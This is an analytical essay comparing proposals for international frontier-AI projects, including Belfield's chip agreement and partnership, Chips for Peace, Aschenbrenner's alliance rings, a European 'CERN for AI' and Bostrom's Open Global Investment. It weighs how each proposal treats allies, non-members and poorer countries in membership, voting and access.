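Most of these countries have something the United States needs. The Netherlands and the East Asian allies make chips or chipmaking equipment. Britain and Canada have AI researchers and a long record of sharing intelligence with Washington. Canada and France have plenty of cheap electricity. A democracy with none of these things would have less to bargain with, and Belfield gives no procedure for applying. The paper does suggest one possible entry condition, joining a Secure Chips Agreement.

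### What the Secure Chips Agreement would require

Belfield models this agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. An International AI Agency would play the IAEA's part by setting safety standards and checking whether states meet them. Each party to the agreement would have to:

- regulate frontier AI at home in line with the agency's standards, which might cover risk assessments before large training runs, protection of model weights and tests before release
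- track its most advanced AI chips from the factory to the data centre and on to their destruction
- refuse to export large quantities of those chips to any state that does not meet the standards

The controls would come in stages. The first would be a chip registry, which would need reports from as few as six companies. Random audits would follow, and then security features built into the chips, such as a way to check their location. Members would withhold chips from states that stayed out only in the last stage. Stockpiling would not protect such a state for long, because new generations of chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. The state could regain access by complying.

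Belfield proposes pressing outsiders in this way because they could become "compute havens", countries that attract AI companies by leaving them unregulated, much as tax havens attract money. Members that had accepted costly rules would not want to supply chips to such countries.

The controls would be narrower than MAGIC's, applying to less than 1 percent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield also describes a compromise that the MAGIC proposal lacks. Manufacturers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so that nobody could join thousands of them into a cluster for frontier training. Members could then sell these limited chips to states barred from buying the unrestricted version. Those states could still run many smaller AI systems.

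The agreement has the same weakness as the NPT, which critics say unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent losing chips because they lack an effective regulatory regime. They might also distrust the International AI Agency, which would judge their regimes and, Belfield thinks, would probably consist of American allies.

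Still, an outsider has more control over its position when it is judged by its conduct rather than its friendships. The American "diffusion rule" of 2025 sorted countries mainly by friendship. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, kept an existing ban on arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and put everyone else in a large middle category. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. Under the rule, a country in the middle category could not have joined the close allies by regulating its AI companies well, whereas under Belfield's agreement a country gets chips by doing so.

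### Five phases, and who gains access in each

Belfield expects the partnership to grow over years or decades.

1. **Agreement on a pilot.** The founding states settle the money, the companies and the site. They promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, because other customers have already ordered the current one. Nobody gets a model yet.
2. **Pilot project.** The partnership builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests throughout. Participating states and partner companies gain access.
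3. **Growth.** If the pilot succeeds, the partners buy newer chips and train a larger model, and they face the same choice again every one to two years. Access expands "in a secure manner", but Belfield does not say whether this means more countries or more users in the same ones.
4. **Absorbing other projects.** Private and national developers join the partnership. Manufacturers sell it the most advanced chips first, or eventually sell them to nobody else. Once the partnership has used the chips, it can pass them to licensed organisations in participating states.
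5. **Agreements with adversaries.** Rival governments receive evidence about what the partnership is doing, but no access to its models.

None of the phases covers admitting another state. The fourth comes closest, since a country might join by merging its national AI project into the joint one, but Belfield discusses such mergers as a way to consolidate development, not as a path to membership.

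The fourth phase also undermines the Secure Chips Agreement. Suppose Brazil adopted every safety standard and let inspectors into its data centres, but remained outside the partnership. The agreement would entitle it to import the best chips. But if manufacturers then sold those chips only to the partnership, Brazil could not buy them, and used chips would go to participating states. Belfield does not reconcile the two arrangements. A government that foresaw the fourth phase would have less reason to accept the agreement.

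### Two ways to use the finished model

Belfield suggests two ways the central cluster's model could be made available to users. In the first, the partnership would keep the weights and run an API through which people in participating countries could use the model.

Under the second option, the partnership would send the weights securely to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country. That organisation could adapt the model to local uses and offer its own API there. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations under the IAEA's supervision. Inspectors would watch the licensed organisations to prevent them from copying the weights or retraining the model to do something dangerous.

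The second route gives an ally more independence, because its services would run on machines in its own territory. It also requires guarding more copies of the weights, so Belfield makes the route conditional on a sufficiently secure system.

Neither route provides access to non-member countries. A licensed company in France would serve users in France, and the design does not provide for an API in Senegal. The partnership could decide to sell access abroad, as American AI companies do today, but Belfield does not promise that it would.

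### The Joint Strike Fighter and its levels

Belfield prefers the Joint Strike Fighter programme to CERN as a comparison because the partnership would exclude rivals. The American-led programme produced the F-35, and its partners joined at one of three levels, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft.

*Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, gives the terms for the development phase. It also describes a status that Belfield does not mention, below the three levels.

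| Status | Countries | Negotiated contribution | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of technical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | Britain | $2.06 billion | 10 | Work on any version of the fighter |
| Level II | Italy, Netherlands | $1.03 billion and $800 million | 5 and 3 | Work on certain versions |
| Level III | Turkey, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway | $125 million to $175 million each | 1 each | The joint development work only |
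| Security cooperation participant | Israel, Singapore | About $50 million each | None | Studies of their own needs, and programme updates |

A partner's level affected how it could use programme information more than how much it could see. GAO found that staff from all partner countries had equal access to most of this information, although some was open only to Americans. But Britain could use the data on any version of the aircraft, including in later national projects, while Norway could use it only for the joint work. Firms from partner countries had to compete for work, so a country's payments did not automatically bring it contracts.

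Belfield does not assign countries to levels in the AI partnership or set a price for each level. One guess is that the top level would hold the model weights and the bottom level would get an API. The order of access would matter more than it does for aircraft. A country that receives its fighters two years late still has modern fighters, but two years is at least one generation of frontier models, so a lower-level partner might always be using the model that the United States had just replaced.

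The analogy fits less well on cost. Belfield puts the fighter's initial research and development at $400 billion, comparable to the cost of a cluster for a training run of 10^29 FLOP. In 2003, GAO estimated about $33 billion for the development phase, and $200 billion for developing and buying some 2,600 aircraft. Costs later rose considerably, but Belfield's figure looks more like the price of a whole fleet than of the research. The allies have never shared research costs on the scale Belfield describes. They contributed $4.5 billion to the fighter's development, about 14 percent of the total, and had no obligation to share overruns.

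The fighter programme was also more generous to non-members in that they could buy the aircraft. A later edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, cites a 2019 projection of 538 aircraft for partner countries and 271 for foreign buyers outside the partnership. Finland and Switzerland have since chosen the F-35, though neither helped develop it. Such buyers receive their aircraft after the partners, and GAO noted that they might pay a levy that goes to the partners. An equivalent for AI would let non-members buy access to the model later than members and at a higher price. Belfield could have borrowed this arrangement along with the three levels.

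### Consulted, but without a vote

Belfield considers three ways for the partners to make decisions together: unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by how much each country pays. Each could lead to deadlock or let the other members outvote the United States. Belfield therefore expects the American government to decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who would have no formal decision-making rights.

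In response to worries about this arrangement, the paper uses two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Allies would have "voice", because they could negotiate terms before joining and raise concerns afterwards, and "exit", because they could always withdraw. The United States would have to keep most of them more or less content or lose their money and resources.

Allies would have less say in the AI partnership than Britain, the most important partner, had in the fighter programme. Britain helped set the aircraft's requirements, which included British military needs, and took part in choosing the main contractor. Every partner had a representative on the executive committee that oversaw the programme. Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements, and all the allies in the AI partnership would apparently be in much the same position, even if they paid billions.

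Belfield's chapter on chips describes "multiparty control", a tool that could change this. The chips in a cluster would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. Belfield calls this "akin to distributing a veto" and proposes it to make smuggled chips useless. Although Belfield does not suggest it, the partnership could also give keys to its members, so that Japan or the Netherlands could block a run it thought reckless. The American government might refuse for the same reason it would refuse a vote.

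Being able to leave the project protects the Netherlands, which could withhold its lithography machines, more than it protects allies with less to withdraw. A country that had contributed only money could stop future payments, but the clusters it had already helped buy would be on American soil, where American national security services would guard them. East Asian allies also depend on the United States for their defence, so a public break would be risky for them.

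An ally has the most bargaining power before it joins, and it regains some each time the partners decide whether to fund the next cluster. It has much less in the fourth phase, when by leaving it could lose both the newest model and the newest chips. An ally that wants a usable right to leave would need to write it into the founding agreement. Most of the fighter partners had such a clause, which let them withdraw from the development phase if their companies received too little work.

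The leading country can also exclude a partner. Turkey was a Level III partner in the F-35 programme and had agreed to contribute $175 million in cash. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020) records that Congress restricted funding for delivering the aircraft to Turkey in a dispute over its purchase of a Russian air defence system. The United States could likewise exclude an ally that relied on the partnership's AI model.

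### What is left for poorer countries

In a footnote on benefits for the Global South, Belfield first gives a fairness argument that everyone should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. Belfield then observes that many international agreements look more like deals, in which each side gives something up, and asks what poorer countries could offer.

Poor countries might be able to bargain for a share of AI's benefits because developers train models on text and images from around the world. This data might count as a resource similar to those covered by the Nagoya Protocol, under which companies that use a country's genetic resources share the benefits with it. Safety concerns might also give poor countries leverage, because misuse of AI there could harm rich countries, just as a laboratory accident could. Belfield concludes that such deals need further research.

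The data argument seems the weaker of the two, because a government cannot take back text that developers have already copied from the internet, whereas it can refuse to let a foreign company collect plants in its forests. It might still bargain over new data, such as medical records or recordings of local languages. Safety offers more lasting leverage, because rich countries will keep needing other governments to catch criminals who misuse AI. But threatening to tolerate such criminals would invite sanctions.

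Poorer countries might get more from the International AI Agency than from the partnership. Belfield wants the agency to promote access as well as safety by helping with skills, computing infrastructure and AI projects for the public good. He mentions French proposals for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "solidarity mechanism" to pay for computing power in developing countries. The fund would equal well under 1 percent of the hundreds of billions that Belfield thinks the largest cluster could cost.

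### Inspections in place of membership

Belfield rules out admitting adversaries because of the risk of espionage. The partnership might instead give them proof that it was not preparing something they should fear. It could tell them when a training run would take place, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. It could also share redacted risk assessments and test results, or even accept inspections. Belfield compares this to the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals.

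A joint project would have an advantage here over a national one, because it would have to produce much of this information anyway to satisfy its own members. An American president would also find it hard to organise a surprise attack in secret if allies and companies had to agree to it. That could reassure rivals somewhat, provided the allies knew what was happening in the cluster.

A rival's position would be closer to that of the other side in an arms control treaty than to that of an observer. It would receive information and might send inspectors, which is more than CERN offers its observers, but it would have no seat at any meeting and could not speak to the members as a group. The true observers in Belfield's analogy were Israel and Singapore, which paid for programme updates but had no staff in the office. The AI partnership has no equivalent status.

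The offer also leaves out much of the world, including Brazil, India and Kenya, which are listed as neither allies nor adversaries. Belfield writes that verifiable commitments could reassure "other states", which might include these countries. But the stated purpose is to keep rivals from panicking, so a rival with missiles could end up knowing more about the project than a friendly country without them.

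Inspectors might confirm that a model had trained for ninety days on a declared number of chips and had passed its safety tests, but they could not confirm what rivals most want to know, which is whether the United States would refrain from using it to weaken a foreign government. The partnership would also redact the evidence itself, at least until outsiders trusted a neutral body to do it. Inspections may come late, as the IAEA's model agreement on inspections did, thirteen years after the agency's founding.

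### What Chips for Peace owes its members

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), the proposal most similar to Belfield's chip agreement, calls for the United States and its democratic allies to form a coalition whose members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. The coalition would have no joint laboratory, and private companies would go on building the models. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology.

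O'Keefe is clearer than Belfield about what poorer countries would receive. The states that gain most from AI would be obliged to contribute to programmes for others. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help with adapting them, computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe also wants these countries to be "in the driver's seat" when the coalition defines the benefits, and to help shape the whole agreement from the start. Membership would be open to most states that accept the package, although O'Keefe leaves undecided whether to limit it to democracies.

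Members would receive most of the benefits. Non-members would face controls on chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. They could obtain high-risk models only on conditions the members set together. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier AI hardware and software.

As with MAGIC, a country without frontier developers would give up little by joining, and under this proposal it could also choose its benefits from a list. The terms look worst for an autocracy that might fail a democracy test it had no chance to influence.

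O'Keefe also notes that a recipient might accept chips and weights, then leave the coalition and keep them. Benefits therefore have to strengthen the recipient but end if it leaves. Cash does not pose this risk, and the provider can switch off a subsidised API. Data centres on the recipient's territory are harder to take back, but a government worried about dependence would want them most. O'Keefe calls for technical and political tools to solve this problem but does not offer any.

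### Aschenbrenner's two rings

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, divides the world more sharply. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts that by about 2027 or 2028 the American government will take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and the computing clusters would be in the United States. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also recommends two international arrangements to accompany it.

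The inner ring in Aschenbrenner's proposal would be a tight alliance to build superintelligence. It would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and other core democracies for their industry. He models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement of the Second World War, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on nuclear weapons. They also agreed that neither country would use the weapons against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

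The outer ring would be open to a broader group of countries, including non-democracies. The alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would:

- give up any superintelligence project of their own
- make safety commitments about the AI they deploy
- accept restrictions on uses that could be military as well as civilian

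This offer to outsiders is more definite than Belfield's, and its promise of non-aggression addresses the fear of attack, which money and API access do not. But Situational Awareness doesn't specify amounts, set out a procedure for joining, or give the outer ring a say in any decision.

The order of events would also favour the alliance. Aschenbrenner expects national security uses to dominate at first, and companies to pursue civilian uses freely only after the world has stabilised. Anyone might still be able to download models a couple of years behind the frontier. *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter, proposes offering China and other adversaries a deal only once it is clear that the United States will win, when they would accept because they had no better option. A country in the outer ring could therefore give up its own project well before it received much in return.

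Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness calls an early safety treaty "fanciful", because a lead of a few months might be decisive and each side would be tempted to break the agreement and race ahead. But if the lead gives that much advantage, countries in the outer ring could not punish the United States for breaking its promises to them either. They would have to rely on American restraint, or on objections from the allies in the inner ring.

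The allies may not be able to do much to restrain the United States. Belfield describes the same wartime cooperation less favourably, saying that Britain and Canada mostly handed over research and scientists, had no part in decisions and were refused access to the bomb after the war. On that account, the Quebec Agreement shows how a leading power can take its partners' help and then exclude them.

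*Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a published reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects the premise that superintelligence must become a weapon that makes one country untouchable. It argues for sharing the benefits, and even some of the power over the most capable systems, with rival nations. This would give outsiders a say that neither of Aschenbrenner's rings offers, though the reply acknowledges many obstacles to such cooperation.

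### How the plans have aged

The published version of Belfield's paper still refers to 2025 as the future and predicts that chip export controls will continue because both American parties support them. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that the controls had loosened by May 2026. The laboratories had not merged, and no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed, although some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines had not yet passed.

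Looser chip controls help non-member countries today because these countries can buy more chips without joining a project. Looser controls also weaken all three designs, which depend on the United States and its allies to keep chips from countries that refuse the terms. If a country can buy the chips it needs on the open market, a coalition has to attract it with benefits, and Belfield's design offers the fewest.

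Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Qatar is a monarchy and would not qualify as one of Belfield's liberal democratic allies. The United States may therefore give less weight to a rich non-member's form of government than these designs assume.

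## CERN for AI: full members, partial members and a route to admission

Under Belfield's plan, allies would pay without getting a vote, and there is no application procedure for countries missing from the list. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European-led laboratory with voting rights for full members, a lower tier for countries the founders trust less, and a procedure for admitting new members.

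The laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It might not compete with the most advanced systems at first, but the Centre wants it to eventually. The laboratory would cost an estimated €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would share the cost. The Centre also wants the laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start, and favours admitting outsiders who would help with this.

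The membership chapter of the CERN for AI proposal contains no ban on training and no chip controls. A country that stayed out would miss what the laboratory offered but would face no penalty for refusing.

### Founders from outside the EU

The founders would be the EU states, the other members of the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. If all these countries joined, there would be 33 founders.

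The Centre has practical reasons for including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. London, Zurich and Toronto are major AI hubs, and all three countries could contribute substantial sums. Britain and Canada also have government AI safety institutes. The Centre particularly admires the British institute for overcoming bureaucratic obstacles while the EU's AI Office struggled to recruit well-known experts. It also hopes the project will help repair relations with Britain after Brexit and strengthen ties with Canada at a time when the United States was turning inward.

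Another reason is that scientists who had worked at the laboratory would take its techniques home. The Centre thinks this would make organisations in their countries more likely to adopt the laboratory's AI. This favours a large membership, but the Centre also worries that more members would mean more leaks and slower decisions.

According to "CERN for AI", the non-EU founders would show that the admission criteria work and set a precedent for later applicants. But their admission would be an easy test of the criteria, because founders can negotiate the rules before accepting them.

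### What full and partial members would get

Only trusted allies could become full members, with voting rights and access to models at the upper security level. Partial members could take part only in lower-security work, such as cloud-based products and non-sensitive basic research. Both would have to meet criteria that the laboratory set in advance and pay to take part, with full members paying substantially more. The Centre suggests that the criteria might cover democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. Such criteria would probably exclude China from full membership at least.

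The Centre's 2024 report, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, describes what each security level would contain. The lower level would hold most of the research, including studies of how models work internally, and many practical applications. It would have the first or second of RAND's five levels of security. The upper level would have the third or fourth, and would contain:

- models whose capabilities had passed a danger threshold
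- defensive work, for example against cyberattacks and disinformation
- a unit that assessed risks from AI and reported them to "the relevant national stakeholders", which may or may not include governments outside the project

A government seeking access to the upper level would also need strong cybersecurity of its own, because otherwise a thief could steal the research from that government instead of from the laboratory.

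Partial membership might become less valuable over time. The Centre would publish the laboratory's early models for anyone to download. Once models became too dangerous for this, it would license the weights to qualified companies in exchange for funding. If they became more dangerous still, the laboratory would keep the weights and run the models itself. At first, a non-member could download, without paying, the same models as a partial member. Later, more of the best work would move to the upper level, which partial members could not access. They might still be able to use the newest model through the cloud, but paying customers of American companies already have similar access.

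The Centre does not set a fee for either tier. Canada contributed €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, a sum that would cover about 0.3 percent of the laboratory's costs for its first three years. Even a much smaller fee could exclude a poor country, and the Centre proposes no free or subsidised tier. Juijn and colleagues suggest sharing the laboratory's revenue only among members, on terms that favour small countries but still reward large ones for investing more.

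The 2024 report also made entry somewhat easier for governments with a poor record on civil liberties. Juijn and colleagues wanted new members to have "easy access" to the lower level, and suggested testing a country's rule of law and freedoms only for admission to the upper level. In the 2025 version, partial members might have to pass a test of values too.

### Universities and companies from non-member countries

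A university or company could join a specific programme even if its government stayed out. For example, if researchers in São Paulo found a promising way to check a model's reasoning, a programme director at the laboratory could bring them into a network of partner institutions and fund their work with a grant. Programmes would usually last five to seven years.

This would mostly be possible in lower-security work. The Centre wants nearly all upper-level programmes to use in-house teams, with very little outside help. Partners' access would depend on how much they were trusted and on their security clearance.

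Companies from member countries could also lose access if the project did not trust them. This could happen to a French company, for example, if it had worrying ties to a government the project did not trust, or if it was on a European sanctions list.

These rules are more generous than MAGIC's, under which researchers outside the laboratory would see only vetted results. They also give Brazil less reason to pay for partial membership, since its best researchers might take part anyway. But those researchers would have to win a place each time, and a programme director could decide not to invite them back.

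### How New Zealand might join

New Zealand already contributes to Horizon Europe, so it is a plausible applicant. It would begin by finding a "champion", an existing member that acts as its main contact. If Canada agreed to be its champion, the two governments would discuss the application, and the members would then vote on it. The Centre borrows this system from the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade agreement that the Centre associates with Singapore.

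New Zealand would avoid negotiating with 33 governments at once, which might make the process faster than the sixteen months Ireland needed to become an associate member of CERN. But Canada could not promise that the others would accept what the two had agreed. The Centre does not explain what happens if nobody volunteers as champion, so a country without allies in the project might never reach a vote. A champion might also demand something in return, such as support in an unrelated trade dispute.

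The vote would presumably take place in the Member Representative Board, which would set the terms of membership and oversee expansion. Each country would nominate a politician or official to represent it, and the board would have to approve the nominee by a supermajority. The board could therefore admit New Zealand but reject its first nominee.

Votes on the board could depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions could require a weighted supermajority. If the board used this rule for admissions, an applicant would gain most by persuading the biggest contributors, since a small founder such as Luxembourg would have little effect on the result.

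### A second vote for the founders

The Centre proposes an additional safeguard for strategic decisions, including changes to the expansion policy. Such decisions could require a supermajority of the full membership and a separate supermajority of the founders, who would negotiate the threshold later.

Suppose they chose two-thirds, gave every country one vote, and later admitted twelve more full members. A proposal would need the support of 30 of the 45 members, including 22 of the 33 founders. If all twelve newcomers and eighteen founders voted to make admission easier, the proposal would have 30 votes but would still fail because it was four founders short. The founders could pass a proposal that every newcomer opposed. It would take seventeen newcomers to block a united group of founders.

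The Centre wants this rule so that new members cannot divert the laboratory from its original mission. That concern is reasonable if membership grows quickly, but the rule would create a permanent difference between full members who pay on the same terms. Weighted votes could increase that difference, because the founders include most of Europe's largest economies.

It is also unclear whether the rule would apply to votes on individual applicants or only to changes in the general policy. If it applied to individual applicants, twelve founders could keep New Zealand out. This is still better for an applicant than the rule at CERN, where a single member can block admission.

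### From suspension to expulsion

The Centre thinks international institutions often lack good rules for dealing with members that misbehave, and cites Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example. Its laboratory could respond in stages by temporarily suspending a member's voting rights, restricting the member's access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases, expelling it. Grounds for expulsion would include passing on technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission.

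The first two penalties would have little effect on partial members, because they would have neither votes nor access to the most sensitive technology. Unless the laboratory devised a penalty milder than expulsion for them, it would have to either expel a partial member that committed an offence or leave the offence unpunished.

"Deliberate obstruction" is also vague enough to worry a full member. A government that repeatedly voted against releasing a powerful model might believe it was protecting the public, while its opponents accused it of obstruction. The Centre does not specify who would judge such a case or whether the accused government could appeal. Expelling a member also would not recover model weights it had already copied.

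### Moving up a tier, or only watching

Some governments might join as partial members in the hope of earning enough trust to become full members. The Centre describes no procedure for this. A partial member might need a new champion and a new vote, or it might move up automatically once it met the stricter criteria. A government would want to know which rule applied before paying, especially since nobody has written the criteria yet.

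The Centre proposes no observer seat either, and mentions observers only when it compares its tiers with those of the original CERN. It also leaves open whether partial members would be represented on the board, so a country could pay every year without ever attending a meeting where other members discussed its terms.

### Why relations with Brussels matter

The Centre asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six possible legal models for the laboratory. The Good Lobby recommended a Joint Undertaking, a public-private partnership under EU law. The EU can set one up quickly. EuroHPC, its Joint Undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. The Centre expects a treaty organisation like CERN to take years.

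Non-EU countries can take part in a Joint Undertaking. Britain, for example, belongs to EuroHPC through its association with EU research programmes. But when participation depends on such an association, a country can lose its place over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Switzerland has reason to worry about this. Its talks with the EU on a framework agreement collapsed in 2021, and its universities regained access to Horizon Europe only in January 2025. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, published soon afterwards, quotes a European Commission spokeswoman on the Commission's own plans for such a project: "Normally this initiative is aimed at EU countries." She added that the reference to CERN was symbolic and did not imply a role for Switzerland, where CERN is based.

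Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI research institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that Swiss access would depend entirely on politics. He pointed out that the EU already excludes non-members from some strategic fields, such as cybersecurity. The Centre's plan places defence against cyberattacks in the upper security level, so EU governments could be reluctant to share some of the work with Switzerland even if it were a founder.

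Max Reddel, who co-wrote the plan, was more hopeful. He argued that a bigger group would be more successful and said that, judging from his conversations in Brussels, Switzerland was still under consideration. The Swiss government was open to the idea in general but had not begun concrete discussions.

### What the EU has built instead

The EU's largest relevant programme would pay for up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running advanced models. The EU invited companies to bid to build them in July 2026. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts the hoped-for investment at more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors.

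The total is close to what the Centre wanted for its laboratory, but the money would go to separate consortia that don't have to build a model together. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Most of the money was still missing when bidding opened. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, counted only about €1 billion in commitments and noted that the chips would still be American. The EU should choose the winners in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

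The gigafactories are more open to foreign investors than to foreign users. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that companies from the United States, Britain, Japan, India and other countries may take part in the bids. But the sites are meant to serve public bodies and private users from the participating states, according to ServerNews' *EuroHPC запускает тендер на строительство до семи ИИ-гигафабрик в Евросоюзе* (2026). So a foreign company could help pay for a gigafactory not intended for researchers in its own country. By contrast, the Centre's plan would let a foreign university join a research programme that the university's government had not helped to fund.

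RAISE, short for Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a smaller effort to give researchers better access to AI. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that companies and foundations pledge computing power, models, data or training. The first donors included the American chipmaker Nvidia and Google DeepMind. A pledge does not make a donor's government a member of a joint laboratory.

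A third programme, launched by 19 EU countries in September 2026, aims to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI, according to *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026).

### Critics who want a real CERN

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue in Science|Business that neither the gigafactories nor the Commission's programme of AI for science resembles CERN. They accuse the Commission of "playing with words".

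The proposal bases this on six features that it credits for CERN's success. Governments founded CERN by treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and secures its funding for decades. It takes only public money and is independent of industry, any single country and the European Commission. Each member country sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing body. Its work is concentrated in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries.

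The Centre's plan would meet only some of these conditions. Juijn and colleagues want one main site for researchers and one to five separate computing sites, and the Centre expects scientists to take knowledge home. But the plan would accept private money, fill the board with political representatives and use EU law instead of a treaty.

The last difference matters most to countries outside the EU. Switzerland belongs to CERN under a convention it signed as an equal, so a dispute with the EU does not threaten its membership. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU members and "like-minded countries" to found the AI laboratory in the same way. The Centre is probably right that this would be slower, and a few years is a long time in AI. A country such as Switzerland might still prefer to wait for a treaty if the faster route made its membership dependent on other negotiations.

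On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland took a faster route by launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

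EFAI is much closer to a joint AI project than the gigafactories are, because several governments are backing a single laboratory. But it is far smaller than the project the Centre proposed. Telecompaper puts EFAI's initial funding at just over €1 billion, about 3 percent of the Centre's estimate for three years. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), EFAI will be a non-profit organisation and private partners have promised it €800 million over five years, so it would not meet Hoos and Irgens's requirement of purely public funding.

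Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which the Centre considered natural founders, are not among the seven. Twenty EU members, including Spain, are also not among them, so the Spanish government now has as much reason as the Swiss government to ask how a country can join later.

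## Open Global Investment: taking part by buying shares

Under Open Global Investment (OGI), a government, a pension fund or a private citizen could take part by buying shares, whereas in the designs so far a country takes part through an agreement its government has signed. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that AGI be built by one or more companies that are owned by investors all over the world and regulated by the country where they are based.

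Bostrom, a philosopher, published the paper in July 2025 and revised it in August. He offers OGI as an option to compare with others and says he has no great conviction in it. OGI is the design closest to what already exists, so part of his advice is to avoid steps, such as nationalisation, that would shut out foreign investors.

### What the five elements mean for a country without an AI company

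1. Investors from any country can buy shares. A country can therefore own part of an AI company without having to build one.
2. The host government makes it hard for itself to seize the company. It might promise by law or treaty not to nationalise it, and the company might put some of its data centres abroad. A country with one of these data centres could seize it as a last resort if the host broke its promises.
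3. The company strengthens its own governance. Its board might meet more often than usual and have extra resources for oversight. This helps to protect small shareholders, but it doesn't give them a seat on the board.
4. The host government sets rules for developing AI responsibly, and may form a partnership with the company. Other countries have no vote on those rules, though they can regulate AI products sold on their own territory.
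5. Governments add international agreements "to whatever extent is desirable and feasible", such as arms control or non-aggression pacts. Only this element could promise anything directly to a country that owned no shares, and it is the vaguest of the five.

### Purchase in place of accession

Existing shareholders don't vote on whether to admit a new one. A state can start with a single share and buy more later, and its citizens can invest even if their government refuses to. A shareholder can also leave easily by selling its shares at the market price, whereas an ally that left Belfield's partnership would get nothing back for the clusters it had helped to buy.

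Shareholders also don't have to give up an AI programme or accept a compute threshold. Bostrom considers one version with several competing companies and another with a single company that governments favour. In the single-company version, however, the United States might restrict rivals' access to chips and press other countries to ban competing projects. Owning shares would not exempt a country from this pressure.

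Open Global Investment has no observer seat, although an outside government might not need one to follow the company's finances. Companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish a good deal about themselves, and a government can read this without buying shares.

The company's share classes could reintroduce conditions of membership. In Bostrom's illustration, all shares earn profits, but a Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. If a company had 900 million Class A shares, 99 million Class B shares and 1 million Class C shares, Class A would earn 90 percent of the profits and have 31 percent of the votes, while Class C would earn 0.1 percent of the profits and have 35 percent of the votes.

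Bostrom suggests anyone could buy Class A shares, but the other two classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. The United States might also offer Class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports. A government that wanted real influence might therefore have to sign an agreement.

### What a small country would get for $1 billion

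Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

If a country of a million people spent $1 billion from its sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) on these shares, it would own about 12 million of them, or 0.07 percent of the company. Bostrom's possible limit of 20 percent for any one country would not affect it, because a stake that large would cost $300 billion.

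Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so the fund's stake would have gained about $340 million on paper. A fund that bought at the opening price would have missed that gain. If Anthropic later became worth $15 trillion without issuing more shares, the stake would be worth $10 billion, or $10,000 for each citizen. The fund could also lose its entire investment if the company failed.

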